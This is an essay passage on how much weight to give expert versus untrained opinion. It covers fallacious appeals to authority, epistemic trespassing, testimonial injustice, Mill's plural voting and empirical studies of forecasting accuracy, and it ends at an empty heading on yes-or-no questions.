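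An appeal to authority is a fallacy when it gives an opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. A famous footballer's opinion of an insurance company deserves almost none, because he is no more likely than anyone else to know. Quoting one professor is misleading if hundreds of equally qualified people reject her view, because it leaves out most of the evidence, as showing only eight of twenty studies would. It is also a mistake to cite Lord Kelvin's doubts about aeroplanes to someone who can see one flying.

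An attack on the speaker is relevant when the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Suppose a company's scientist says that its new drug works, and she would have said so whether or not it did. Her statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Pointing this out removes a reason to believe in the drug, and a listener with no other evidence should return to the credence he had before she spoke, but not go below it. As Yudkowsky notes, a person's biased motives for calling the day sunny don't make it dark outside. It would be a fallacy to conclude from the scientist's salary that the drug doesn't work, or to use her salary to dismiss a calculation that the listener can check.

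Hardwig points out that such attacks matter more to laypeople than to the speaker's peers, who can test her arguments and will find out if she is biased. This holds for reasoning that peers can inspect, but less well for data. Hardwig describes how horrified scientists are when they discover that a colleague has committed fraud, because they had built on results they couldn't have checked. An accusation of faking measurements is therefore as relevant to another physicist as to a layperson.

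## The case for and against discounting views by training

Discounting a person's view can mean giving it less credence, giving it less attention, or giving the person less say in a decision. If the uncle who farms nearby offers a forecast, the wedding planner could think it less likely to be right than the professional's, end the phone call before he explains it, or leave him out of the decision about moving the party indoors.

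Giving his forecast less credence, ending the call and denying him a say each need a separate justification. She should give his forecast less credence if people like him are right less often. Ending the call makes sense only if his reasons are unlikely to change her mind enough to justify the time. Whether he should have a say may have little to do with how well he forecasts the weather, since he may be paying for the marquee.

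Ignoring a view also doesn't make it false. An editor who never opens letters from amateurs should still think each one is as likely to be right as amateurs' letters usually are.

### Why training should count

1. Trained people are right more often than untrained people about questions in their field.
2. Listeners can't afford to check every claim for themselves.
3. Credentials are harder to fake than confidence.
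4. So a listener who knows little else about two speakers should give more credence to the trained one, and hear her first.

The first premise has to be tested by measurement, and whether it is true depends on the field. The website Clearer Thinking contrasts microchip design, where experts from reputable institutions will know more than almost any non-expert, with fields on shakier foundations, where a credential may mean much less.

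The second premise is hard to deny, since nobody can check most of what they believe, as Hardwig found with his own beliefs. But it mainly justifies giving less attention to the views of untrained people. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 papers, each of which takes an hour to check. Trained authors wrote 200 of them, and 10 per cent of those are sound, compared with 1 per cent of the other 800. If she has 100 hours, she will find about ten sound papers by reading only trained authors, and about three by choosing at random.

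If she has 300 hours, she can read all the papers by trained authors and spend the last 100 hours on the rest. If she chose from the rest at random, she would find one more sound paper. But if a two-minute skim could eliminate nine-tenths of the unsound papers and none of the sound ones, she could skim all 800 in 27 hours and use the remaining time to find six or seven of the eight sound ones. Credentials are most useful for deciding what to read when there is no quick way to judge the content.

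The third premise is about what a listener can learn from a speaker's manner. Suppose 80 per cent of people who know a subject sound confident about it, but so do 60 per cent of people who don't. Suppose half of those who know it have a degree in it, compared with 5 per cent of those who don't. Confidence then has a likelihood ratio of 4/3, and a degree has one of 10. A listener who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the speaker knows the subject should move to 0.57 if the speaker sounds confident, to 0.91 if she has a degree, and to 0.34 if she doesn't have one. With these figures, having a degree is much stronger evidence of knowledge than lacking one is of ignorance.

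### Rough measures, closed fields and shared errors

A degree is a crude measure of what someone knows, which is a reason to treat it as a starting point and rely on it less as better evidence comes in. If the planner has compared her uncle's forecasts with the weather for ten summers, she can largely ignore his lack of training. But she will never collect that evidence if she stops listening to him because he has no degree.

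A more serious objection is that the people who award credentials are members of the field themselves. Astrologers could set a hard examination and award a diploma that nobody could fake, but it would show only that the holder had learned astrology. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he dismisses their claims because he doesn't think these amount to a reliable method.

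So outsiders need some evidence, beyond the assurances of a field's own experts, that its methods work. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that chemists can easily provide it, because they can make useful things happen and tell other people how to repeat them. A similar test is harder to identify in literature, religion or philosophy. Where there is no such test, credentials deserve less weight, but that is no reason to prefer people without them.

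Outsiders can also be too quick to dismiss a field. Many philosophers in other areas have told Ballantyne, who studies the theory of knowledge, that one of its best-known problems was "a complete waste of time". In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey in which many people distrusted scientists about topics such as vaccines and climate change. Those people tended to believe that scientists can say whatever they like, while respondents who knew how scientific methods limit what scientists can claim were more trusting. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people see no difference between a scientist's training and an astrologer's.

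People who trained together may also make the same mistakes. Smith cites the physicist Richard Feynman's account of how experimenters adjusted their values for the electron's charge to keep them close to earlier results. He also credits the journalist Zeynep Tufekci with being right about masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when official health agencies were wrong.

Experts who always make the same mistakes provide no more evidence than one of them would, however many of them agree. Suppose such experts are right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, so that their agreement supports a credence of 0.9. If an outsider who is right 80 per cent of the time and errs independently disagrees with them, the credence should fall to 0.69. If the outsider is right only 60 per cent of the time, it should fall to 0.86.

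So a competent outsider's dissent can be well worth hearing, even though each expert is more likely to be right than the outsider. Smith's examples don't show how often such dissent is correct, and he acknowledges that outsiders also included the cranks who played down the virus.

### People wrongly disbelieved

Discounting can also wrong the speaker. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses that term for cases in which prejudice makes a hearer give someone too little credibility. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but her fiancé's father dismisses this as female intuition. A more serious example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. The white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape, even though his lawyer has shown that the attacker led with his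 left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled.

Fricker thinks a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. By that standard, giving less credence to an untrained person's view on a technical question isn't unjust in itself. Honest mistakes about a person's training aren't unjust either. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and therefore gives his opinions about ethics less weight than she would give a colleague's. He is actually a medical ethicist, and Fricker considers the mistake bad luck. Even if the ethicist had searched carelessly, she would have been foolish rather than unjust.

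Fricker describes two cases of prejudice against a kind of training: journal referees with a dogmatic bias against one research method, and scientists at a conference who dismissed philosophers of science as out of touch. She calls the injustice in such cases *incidental*, because the prejudice doesn't affect its targets in other parts of their lives. Racial prejudice does, and she calls the injustice it causes *systematic*. Contempt for people without degrees may be closer to the systematic kind, since it could affect how a doctor, an employer and a jury all treat the same person.

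Credentials can also reflect earlier unfairness. Suppose one group has had little access to university, so only 10 per cent of its members who know a subject have a degree in it, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't. Learning that someone from this group has no degree should lower a listener's credence that he knows the subject from 0.5 to 0.48, rather than to 0.34 as before. A listener who follows Fricker's standard will therefore discount people less for lacking a degree if they had little chance to get one.

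Ignoring credentials altogether might not help, because listeners would still judge speakers by other signs. Fricker notes that accent can strongly affect credibility, especially when two people meet only once. A medical licence gives some protection to a doctor whose accent counts against her.

Training is irrelevant to many questions. Tom Robinson needed no expertise to tell the jury what had happened to him. Satta (2022) explains in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* that American federal courts distinguish lay witnesses, who testify about what they perceived, from expert witnesses, who testify on the basis of their specialised knowledge or training.

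### Experts who leave their field

People can also give someone too much credence because of their training. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and concluded that it was wrong, but Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence.

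On Ballantyne's account, a field is a set of questions, and an expert has both enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill or both. Trespassing is harder to notice on what he calls *hybridized* questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. To explain the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether people have free will used to be a question for philosophers, but neuroscientists and psychologists now offer evidence about it too.

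A mechanic who has run a quick, reliable test for an engine fault can ignore a slower test that she hasn't run. But an expert who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that her own field's methods are enough. This is higher-order evidence, and Ballantyne thinks it should lower her confidence unless she has a good defence. He considers three:

- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* This is his reason for dismissing astrology, but outsiders usually have to do a lot of work before they can say it with confidence.
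- *Her own field's evidence settles the question.* If it did, it would be hard to explain why well-informed people still disagree.
- *Her skills transfer to the other field.* He expects this to be one of the most common defences, and psychologists have tested how well skills transfer.

In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. Some had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it. But the new task was very similar to the old one. In another study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school.

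Professional skills sometimes partly transfer to other subjects. Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution. Historians from other specialities explained the events better than the students, but not as well as specialists in American history. People may also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Researchers asked middle-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that he only had to add.

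Even if a trespasser's skills transfer, she may still lack the other field's evidence. She may not realise this, because people who know little about a subject are often bad at recognising how little they know, a tendency called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other field or to be confident only about narrower questions within their own. They can also ask a colleague in the other field to test their answer. He compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross someone else's land.

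### Neighbours and squatters

Some philosophers think experts are justified in judging questions outside their own fields more often than Ballantyne allows. Their alternative, *epistemic neighbourliness*, compares experts in adjoining fields to neighbouring farmers, who know enough about one another's land to be useful there. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the blood specialist in charge knows that the patient can't absorb enough food to qualify for one. The blood specialist can reject the advice without being an oncologist, because the two doctors share a background in medicine and she knows more about the patient's overall condition. A hospital lawyer may speak with authority about how the hospital's rules define brain death, though not about which sedative to use.

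This seems a better test than someone's field, because it checks whether she can answer the particular question. Ballantyne could accept much of it, since he doesn't count someone with the necessary evidence and skills as a trespasser. But the two sides would still disagree about how suspicious to be when an expert judges a question outside her field.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley agree that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a trespasser also needs to know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the field's opinions and debates very seriously. Pauling fell short of that when he accused the researchers of fraud.

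Smith asks who decides where the boundaries are. Ballantyne calls the biologist Richard Dawkins a trespasser on religion and says that philosophers of religion agree. Smith replies that Dawkins has made religion his main subject for at least a decade, and that clergy and sociologists may have as good a claim to it as philosophers do. A group whose members certify one another and warn everyone else off may have no special right to the question it claims.

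Smith also thinks Ballantyne overlooks what outsiders contribute. In a study he cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to overcome workers' reluctance to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. The journalist David Epstein describes 21 problems that chemists at the drug company Eli Lilly couldn't solve. InnoCentive, a company Eli Lilly had started, posted them online, and outsiders solved just over a third.

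These are good reasons to listen to outsiders, especially when a bad suggestion does little harm and a good one is easy to test. They are weaker reasons to believe an outsider on a question like the existence of God, where people don't agree on how to test the answer.

### Saying when one is not an expert

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken offers a guideline that lets experts speak outside their field without misleading people. As Satta reports it, they should make clear that they are not giving expert testimony whenever listeners are likely to think they are, or could reasonably think so. Die Junge Akademie's *A Guide to Science Communication* (2025) likewise lists respect for the limits of expertise among its wishes for journalism. Following Gerken's guideline takes little effort, but speakers have to notice that they have left their field.

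Satta thinks the guideline is unsuitable for courts. He proposes that expert witnesses should not make claims outside their expertise that normally only a qualified expert could make. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face while trying to escape. A jury convicted him of attempted murder. In Texas that crime requires an act that could have caused death, but saliva does not transmit HIV.

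The court heard four expert witnesses, three of them for the prosecution. One was a psychologist with no medical training, and another was an orthopaedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own. Both testified that people had caught HIV through saliva. The third, a specialist in infectious diseases, called the chance of transmission low but not zero. The defence's witness directed an HIV research programme and said that nobody had ever shown this to happen. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said such transmission was possible.

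All four witnesses had doctorates, so counting credentials would have favoured the prosecution three to one. The jurors needed to ask whether each witness's training matched the question. If they had discounted the psychologist and the surgeon, they would still have heard that the chance was not zero, but would have set aside the testimony that such infections had happened.

### Extra votes for the educated

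Knowing who is more likely to be right doesn't settle who should decide. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that everyone with an interest in a decision should have a voice in it, but not an equal one. He accepted that people may follow their own opinions in their private affairs, even when those opinions are unwise. But when business partners disagree, one of them has to give way, and Mill thought it worse for the partner with better judgment to do so. In national affairs, he argued, nobody has to give way completely, because a state can count everyone's vote while giving some people extra votes.

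Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought rough comparisons between large groups were possible. He rejected property as a test because wealth depends too much on luck. He suggested two or more votes for university graduates, professionals, and people who had worked for about three years in jobs such as banker or foreman. Anyone else, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. Many interpreters believe he meant this as a temporary measure, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he wanted it to be permanent.

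Mill also insisted that people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else put together, since they could then make laws for their own benefit. If 10 per cent of voters have three votes each, they cast 25 per cent of all votes, which is within this limit, but if 40 per cent have two each, they cast 57 per cent. Once more than a third of voters qualify, giving each of them even a second vote would break Mill's limit.

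The philosopher David Estlund agrees that some people are better judges of political questions than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to govern everyone else as long as Catholicism was true.

Estlund thinks political expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including many who are mistaken about other things. He doubts that any ranking of voters would meet this condition. Educated people, for example, might share some trait that distorts their moral judgment. The economist Bryan Caplan, to whom he was replying, had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but there could be other traits that nobody has thought of. Estlund's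 argument requires only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a trait, and he doesn't claim that one exists.

Mill accepted a similar condition, since he wanted distinctions between voters that people in general could understand and accept. But he thought only fools would resent the idea that some people's opinions deserve more weight than their own. Estlund's prediction seems more realistic, at least about votes. A person can trust an engineer's opinion of a bridge and still object to engineers getting two votes on whether to pay for it.

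Caplan answers in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, often without knowing better. A panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff is protecting consumers from that majority. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and argues that states shouldn't let uninformed and irrational people vote. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses his answer to Estlund, which is that he only needs to claim that ignorant voters shouldn't have power over other people, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule.

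These replies show that equal voting needs a defence too. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considers one based on symmetry. In a democracy everyone is subject to other people's power, but any two people have the same legal power over each other. Giving some people extra votes would end that symmetry.

Estlund leaves open whether a right to symmetry would be absolute. Adults may overrule a young child because the child is much less competent and could make serious mistakes. Estlund asks whether a large enough gap in competence between voters could similarly justify unequal votes. He thinks supporters of democracy must answer this challenge, and he doesn't suggest that they can't. If the comparison with children is right, graduates' somewhat better judgment would not be enough to justify giving them extra votes. Other voters would also have to fall below some minimum level of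 competence.

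## How much more accurate experts are

Experts' opinions deserve more weight only if experts are right more often. Researchers have tested this by asking participants questions whose answers they couldn't look up, then checking the replies against what happened. Some compared experts with laypeople, and others compared eminent experts with less eminent ones. The two comparisons can give different results, because a professor may forecast no better than a junior colleague even if both do much better than the public.

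### Economists and the German public

In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economists at German universities to predict the results of an experiment on public opinion. In the experiment, run in 2020, 3,133 adults in Germany said whether public spending on schools should rise. Some got no information about current spending, some first read that it was €7,300 a year per pupil, and the rest could click a link to see that figure. Another 1,024 adults answered the same prediction questions as the economists.

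| Share wanting higher spending | Result | Economists' average forecast | Laypeople's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Figure shown | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Figure available by link | 72% | 53% | 40% |
| Change from showing the figure | −18 points | −16 points | −6 points |
| Change from offering the link | −5 points | −12 points | −7 points |

The economists were closer on all three levels of support, although the laypeople were predicting the opinions of people like themselves. The economists also accurately predicted the effect of showing the figure, but the laypeople came closer on the effect of offering the link. Only 23 per cent of the people offered the link clicked on it, and the economists may have expected many more to.

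Missing information explained only part of the laypeople's error. The researchers told about a thousand other laypeople that 78 per cent of people had favoured higher spending in a similar survey the year before, and they still predicted only 53 per cent on average. About half of the laypeople said they had gone by gut feeling, while 68 per cent of the economists said they had used knowledge or deduction. Laypeople who used knowledge or deduction predicted 57 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for those who went by gut feeling. But laypeople who said they knew of related studies were less accurate than the rest, so some of them had probably misremembered or misapplied what they had read.

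Economists who specialised in education made almost the same predictions as other economists. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that the economists' advantage came from general forecasting skill, not narrow knowledge. That is plausible, but only about ten of the economists, or about 8 per cent, had published on the economics of education. The study also covers just three closely related results from one survey, so it can't show how large economists' advantage would be on inflation or tax.

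### Rank, citations and the choice of measure

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, compared experts with laypeople and with one another. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task under 18 schemes meant to motivate them, such as payment for results or comparison with other workers. The researchers told 208 academics, including economists and psychologists, how three of the schemes had turned out, and asked them to forecast the average score under each of the other 15. They put the same questions to 147 PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers.

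The academics' individual forecasts missed by an average of 8 per cent of the typical score. Undergraduates did somewhat worse, MBA students clearly worse, and online workers much worse. But DellaVigna and Pope found that the academics were no better at putting the schemes in the right order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, individuals in every group scored about 0.4. The online workers' average forecast scored 0.95, and the academics' average forecast scored 0.83.

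These results are compatible because someone can misjudge every score and still get the order right. Suppose three schemes lead to scores of 1,500, 1,800 and 2,000. A worker who predicts 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 is wrong by 500 points each time but ranks the schemes correctly. An economist who predicts 1,700, 1,650 and 2,000 has much smaller errors but ranks the two weaker schemes in the wrong order. A manager choosing the best scheme needs only the order and might do as well to ask the workers, but a manager who has to budget for the result needs the economist's closer estimates.

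More eminent academics were no more accurate on either measure. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations had larger errors. Having written a paper on the idea behind a scheme made no difference. The academics had predicted that their highly cited colleagues would do better.

Accuracy on one payment scheme was a more useful sign of accuracy on the others. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on one scheme were on average 30 points more accurate on the rest. Among academics the difference was only 9 points. DellaVigna and Pope combined such results with signs of effort and confidence to pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group beat the academics by 15 per cent on other forecasts.

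The researchers recruited the academics from participants in behavioural research conferences, so even the least cited of them knew the subject. Differences in training can have little effect on accuracy within such a group even if training makes the group much more accurate than everyone else. Similarly, years of practice may not predict which violinist in a professional orchestra plays best, but any of them will play better than a beginner. PhD students were at least as accurate as the academics, which suggests that any improvement from training comes early.

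### Reputation in six workshops

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants described their training and experience to one another, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on test questions. A person's status was the average rating the others gave her. Finally, the participants estimated five to ten quantities in their own field, some of them from experiments not yet published.

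People broadly agreed on who would do well. Their ratings of themselves closely matched the ratings they got from others, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. In every workshop, participants with more years of experience got higher ratings.

Status did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the workshops. But a group of 13 to 25 people can reveal only a strong relationship. With 13 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Participants answered the questions before and after discussing them, which gives 12 correlations across the workshops. In nine of these, people of higher status were closer to the truth. When the workshops are pooled, the correlation between status and accuracy is about 0.19 before the discussion and 0.18 after it, both just short of significance.

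So status may have been a weak sign of accuracy, but it wouldn't reliably identify the best expert in a group. Burgman and colleagues say the only way to find that person is to test everyone. They didn't test any laypeople, so their results don't show whether these experts know more about animal diseases or frogs than the public does.

### Political forecasts and superforecasters

Experts look much less accurate when researchers ask them to predict world events. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford 2026) recounts. He then collected predictions over many years from academics, economists, policymakers and journalists. *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (Mizrahi 2013) reports that these experts were only slightly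 more accurate than chance, and much less accurate than fixed procedures for making predictions.

This finding depends partly on which questions he asked. Nobody asks a political scientist whether France will still have a parliament next month, though she would get almost every such question right. A study that leaves out easy questions measures how well experts do when the outcome is uncertain, which is a poor measure of how much they know.

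Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts on national security and looked for people who did unusually well. It called the best of them superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report that reviews this research, describes them as rare people who consistently beat even a crowd's average forecast. It adds that specialists often forecast poorly in their own subject, and that being a superforecaster in one field doesn't guarantee success in another.

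According to research cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), ordinary forecasters tend to give probabilities in multiples of 10 per cent, while superforecasters are more likely to give precise figures such as 62 or 17 per cent. Skilled forecasters also revise their estimates more often and in smaller steps. As in DellaVigna and Pope's study, a person's accuracy on earlier questions was a good predictor of how well she would forecast, while her background was a poor one.

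The organisers chose superforecasters for their forecasting records, whereas researchers usually choose specialists for their jobs. Specialists with equally good records might do better than superforecasters, so the comparison doesn't show that general skill beats specialist knowledge.

### Specialists and superforecasters on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about dangers including pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

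Specialists forecasting in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters, and both were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, puts the public 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a group and its bottom 3 per cent. But the typical specialist or superforecaster failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

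The overall tie conceals differences between subjects. The table shows how much probability each group gave to four results in AI that actually occurred.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
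| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but specialists gave each result more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. Treating the four results as independent gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the specialists' forecasts. The real ratio is much lower, because faster progress in AI generally would raise the scores on all four.

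The superforecasters' predictions about climate technology were more accurate than the specialists'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

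Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters about both technologies, but were more accurate only about AI, where progress was fast. This may be because the AI specialists understood their subject better. But specialists may also tend to be optimistic about whatever technology they work on, in which case the AI specialists' forecasts were better by luck, because AI happened to progress quickly.

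More recent forecasts about AI fit either explanation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like those that carry a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

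Company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims, but it didn't make these claims less accurate than other people's. Todd's comparison covers a single technology, though, and almost everyone was too pessimistic about it. When that happens, the most optimistic group will have the best record, whether its optimism comes from knowledge or enthusiasm.

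A good short-term record may also be weak evidence of accuracy on longer forecasts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist in the 2022 tournament gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on such risks.

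### When experience improves judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for past cases to be a guide to new ones, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those regularities.

The two forecasters who disagree about Saturday's rain meet both conditions, because weather follows patterns and they find out within days whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues note that studies in which judgment improved with experience, including some on weather forecasting, come from settings where feedback is personal, unambiguous and immediate. A political analyst meets neither condition. Revolutions are rare and differ from one another, and by the time her prediction fails, she may have forgotten exactly what she said or found an excuse for it.

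The conditions also help explain why economists can forecast better than the public while professors forecast no better than students. People respond to money and information in fairly regular ways, which economists study. But DellaVigna and Pope point out that researchers seldom record forecasts of experiments. A professor may therefore spend thirty years giving opinions about what will work without learning how often she is right, so her extra experience gives her little extra feedback.

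Superforecasters get feedback because tournament organisers ask precise questions and score the answers. Feedback doesn't make politics more regular, and it probably explains only part of their success, since the organisers also selected them for doing well. Todd's record is a small example of the value of feedback. In early 2025 he assumed AI progress might partly return to an earlier, slower trend, and he misread how test scores tend to rise. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of the year and forecast better afterwards.

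Even in a regular environment, experts may not beat a simple rule, because the rule can be based on the same regularity. That may be why forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't beat rules that predicted no change or extended a trend. Experts should have a larger advantage when they can see that a trend is about to break.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and experts often have other ways to reach an answer. An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse in 2130 without feedback on any forecast that far ahead, because observation has tested the theory she uses. It can also be hard to judge in advance whether an environment is regular enough. If the only evidence that a field is regular is that its experts forecast well, we can't use its regularity to explain why they do. Feedback is easier to check, because anyone can ask a doctor or an analyst how soon she usually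 learns that she was wrong.

### Is expert opinion weak evidence?

Mizrahi uses findings such as Tetlock's to argue that an expert's opinion is poor evidence in general:

1. An argument from expert opinion is weak unless the fact that an expert says something makes it significantly more likely to be true.
2. Studies show that experts' opinions are only slightly more accurate than chance.
3. So arguments from expert opinion are weak.

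He means cases in which an expert's word is the only reason to believe a claim. He excludes cases in which the expert is just reporting what most people in her field accept. To support the first premise, he asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55 per cent of the time.

On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 55 per cent of the time is nearly useless, because its answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.2. But a watch face can show 720 different minutes. If a watch shows the correct one 55 per cent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to show any of the rest, its reading has a likelihood ratio of almost 900. Someone with no other idea of the time should raise their credence in that minute from about 0.001 to 0.55.

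The same point affects some of Mizrahi's evidence. He cites a finding that a doctor's diagnosis has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong in a way that could seriously harm the patient. That rate is alarming, but someone who guessed among the many possible illnesses would do far worse.

Mizrahi has stronger evidence that fixed procedures can beat experts. At Cook County Hospital, emergency staff were 70 per cent better at recognising chest pain that wasn't a heart attack when they followed a fixed procedure than when they used their own judgment. That is a good reason to use the procedure where there is one, but it doesn't make a doctor's opinion weak evidence for a patient who has nothing better.

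Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replies to Mizrahi that experts don't only make risky predictions. A historian who says when a treaty was signed is much more likely to be right than one who says when the next war will start, so poor forecasts don't show that everything experts say is doubtful. Seidel also notes that most of Mizrahi's evidence comes from politics, economics, psychology and medicine, where many causes interact. Physics and chemistry may be different. Even in an uncertain field, experts can know something useful. Someone who knows nothing about Chinese football would predict the winner of a match better by asking the national coach than by tossing a coin.

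Seidel also argues, less helpfully, that if an expert is by definition someone who knows much more than most people, then anyone who does no better than chance isn't an expert. Seidel admits that this definition could prevent any evidence from counting against claims about experts. It also doesn't help a listener decide whether to believe the people whom others call experts.

Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, answers that his evidence isn't limited to predictions. In one study, clinical neuropsychologists failed to detect adolescents who were faking brain damage with almost no instructions except to be convincing. In another, experts were worse than novices at predicting how well beginners would do at tasks such as assembling a Lego set. He also says that Seidel has to show that the fields in these studies are special.

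That seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Mizrahi's second premise is about experts in general, so he needs evidence from a wide range of fields. Studies of neuropsychologists and political analysts can't show that weather forecasters or chemists do little better than chance.

Seidel's last objection is that Mizrahi's argument undermines itself, because he relies on experts to tell him what the studies found. Mizrahi replies that he trusts the researchers to have followed proper procedures and accepts their results because experiments produced them, so he needn't accept the researchers' opinions. The distinction is real, since someone can trust a laboratory's measurements while doubting its director's predictions. But Mizrahi hasn't repeated the experiments, so he still has to trust that the researchers are competent and honest enough to report correctly what they did and observed.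 Much of what laypeople learn from experts consists of similar reports, so his argument doesn't challenge most everyday trust in experts.

Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, thinks the two men partly talk past each other because they use "expert" and "opinion" differently. He agrees with Mizrahi that experts' predictions are unreliable, and with Seidel that this doesn't discredit expert opinion as a whole. Even his claim about predictions is too broad, since it would include forecasts of tomorrow's weather, which are generally reliable.

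In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Experts can share these biases and still be much more accurate. The economists and the laypeople in Germany both underestimated public support for spending on schools, but without any information about current spending, the economists' average forecast was 12 points too low and the laypeople's was 30.

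## How to set the weights

How much extra weight a more accurate adviser should get depends on whether the advisers give verdicts, estimates or credences, and on how likely they are to make the same mistakes. Mathematicians have worked out the best weights for simple cases in which the advisers' accuracy is known. In practice people have to estimate accuracy, often from a short record, and weights that are best in theory may then do worse than a plain average.

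### Yes-or-no questions

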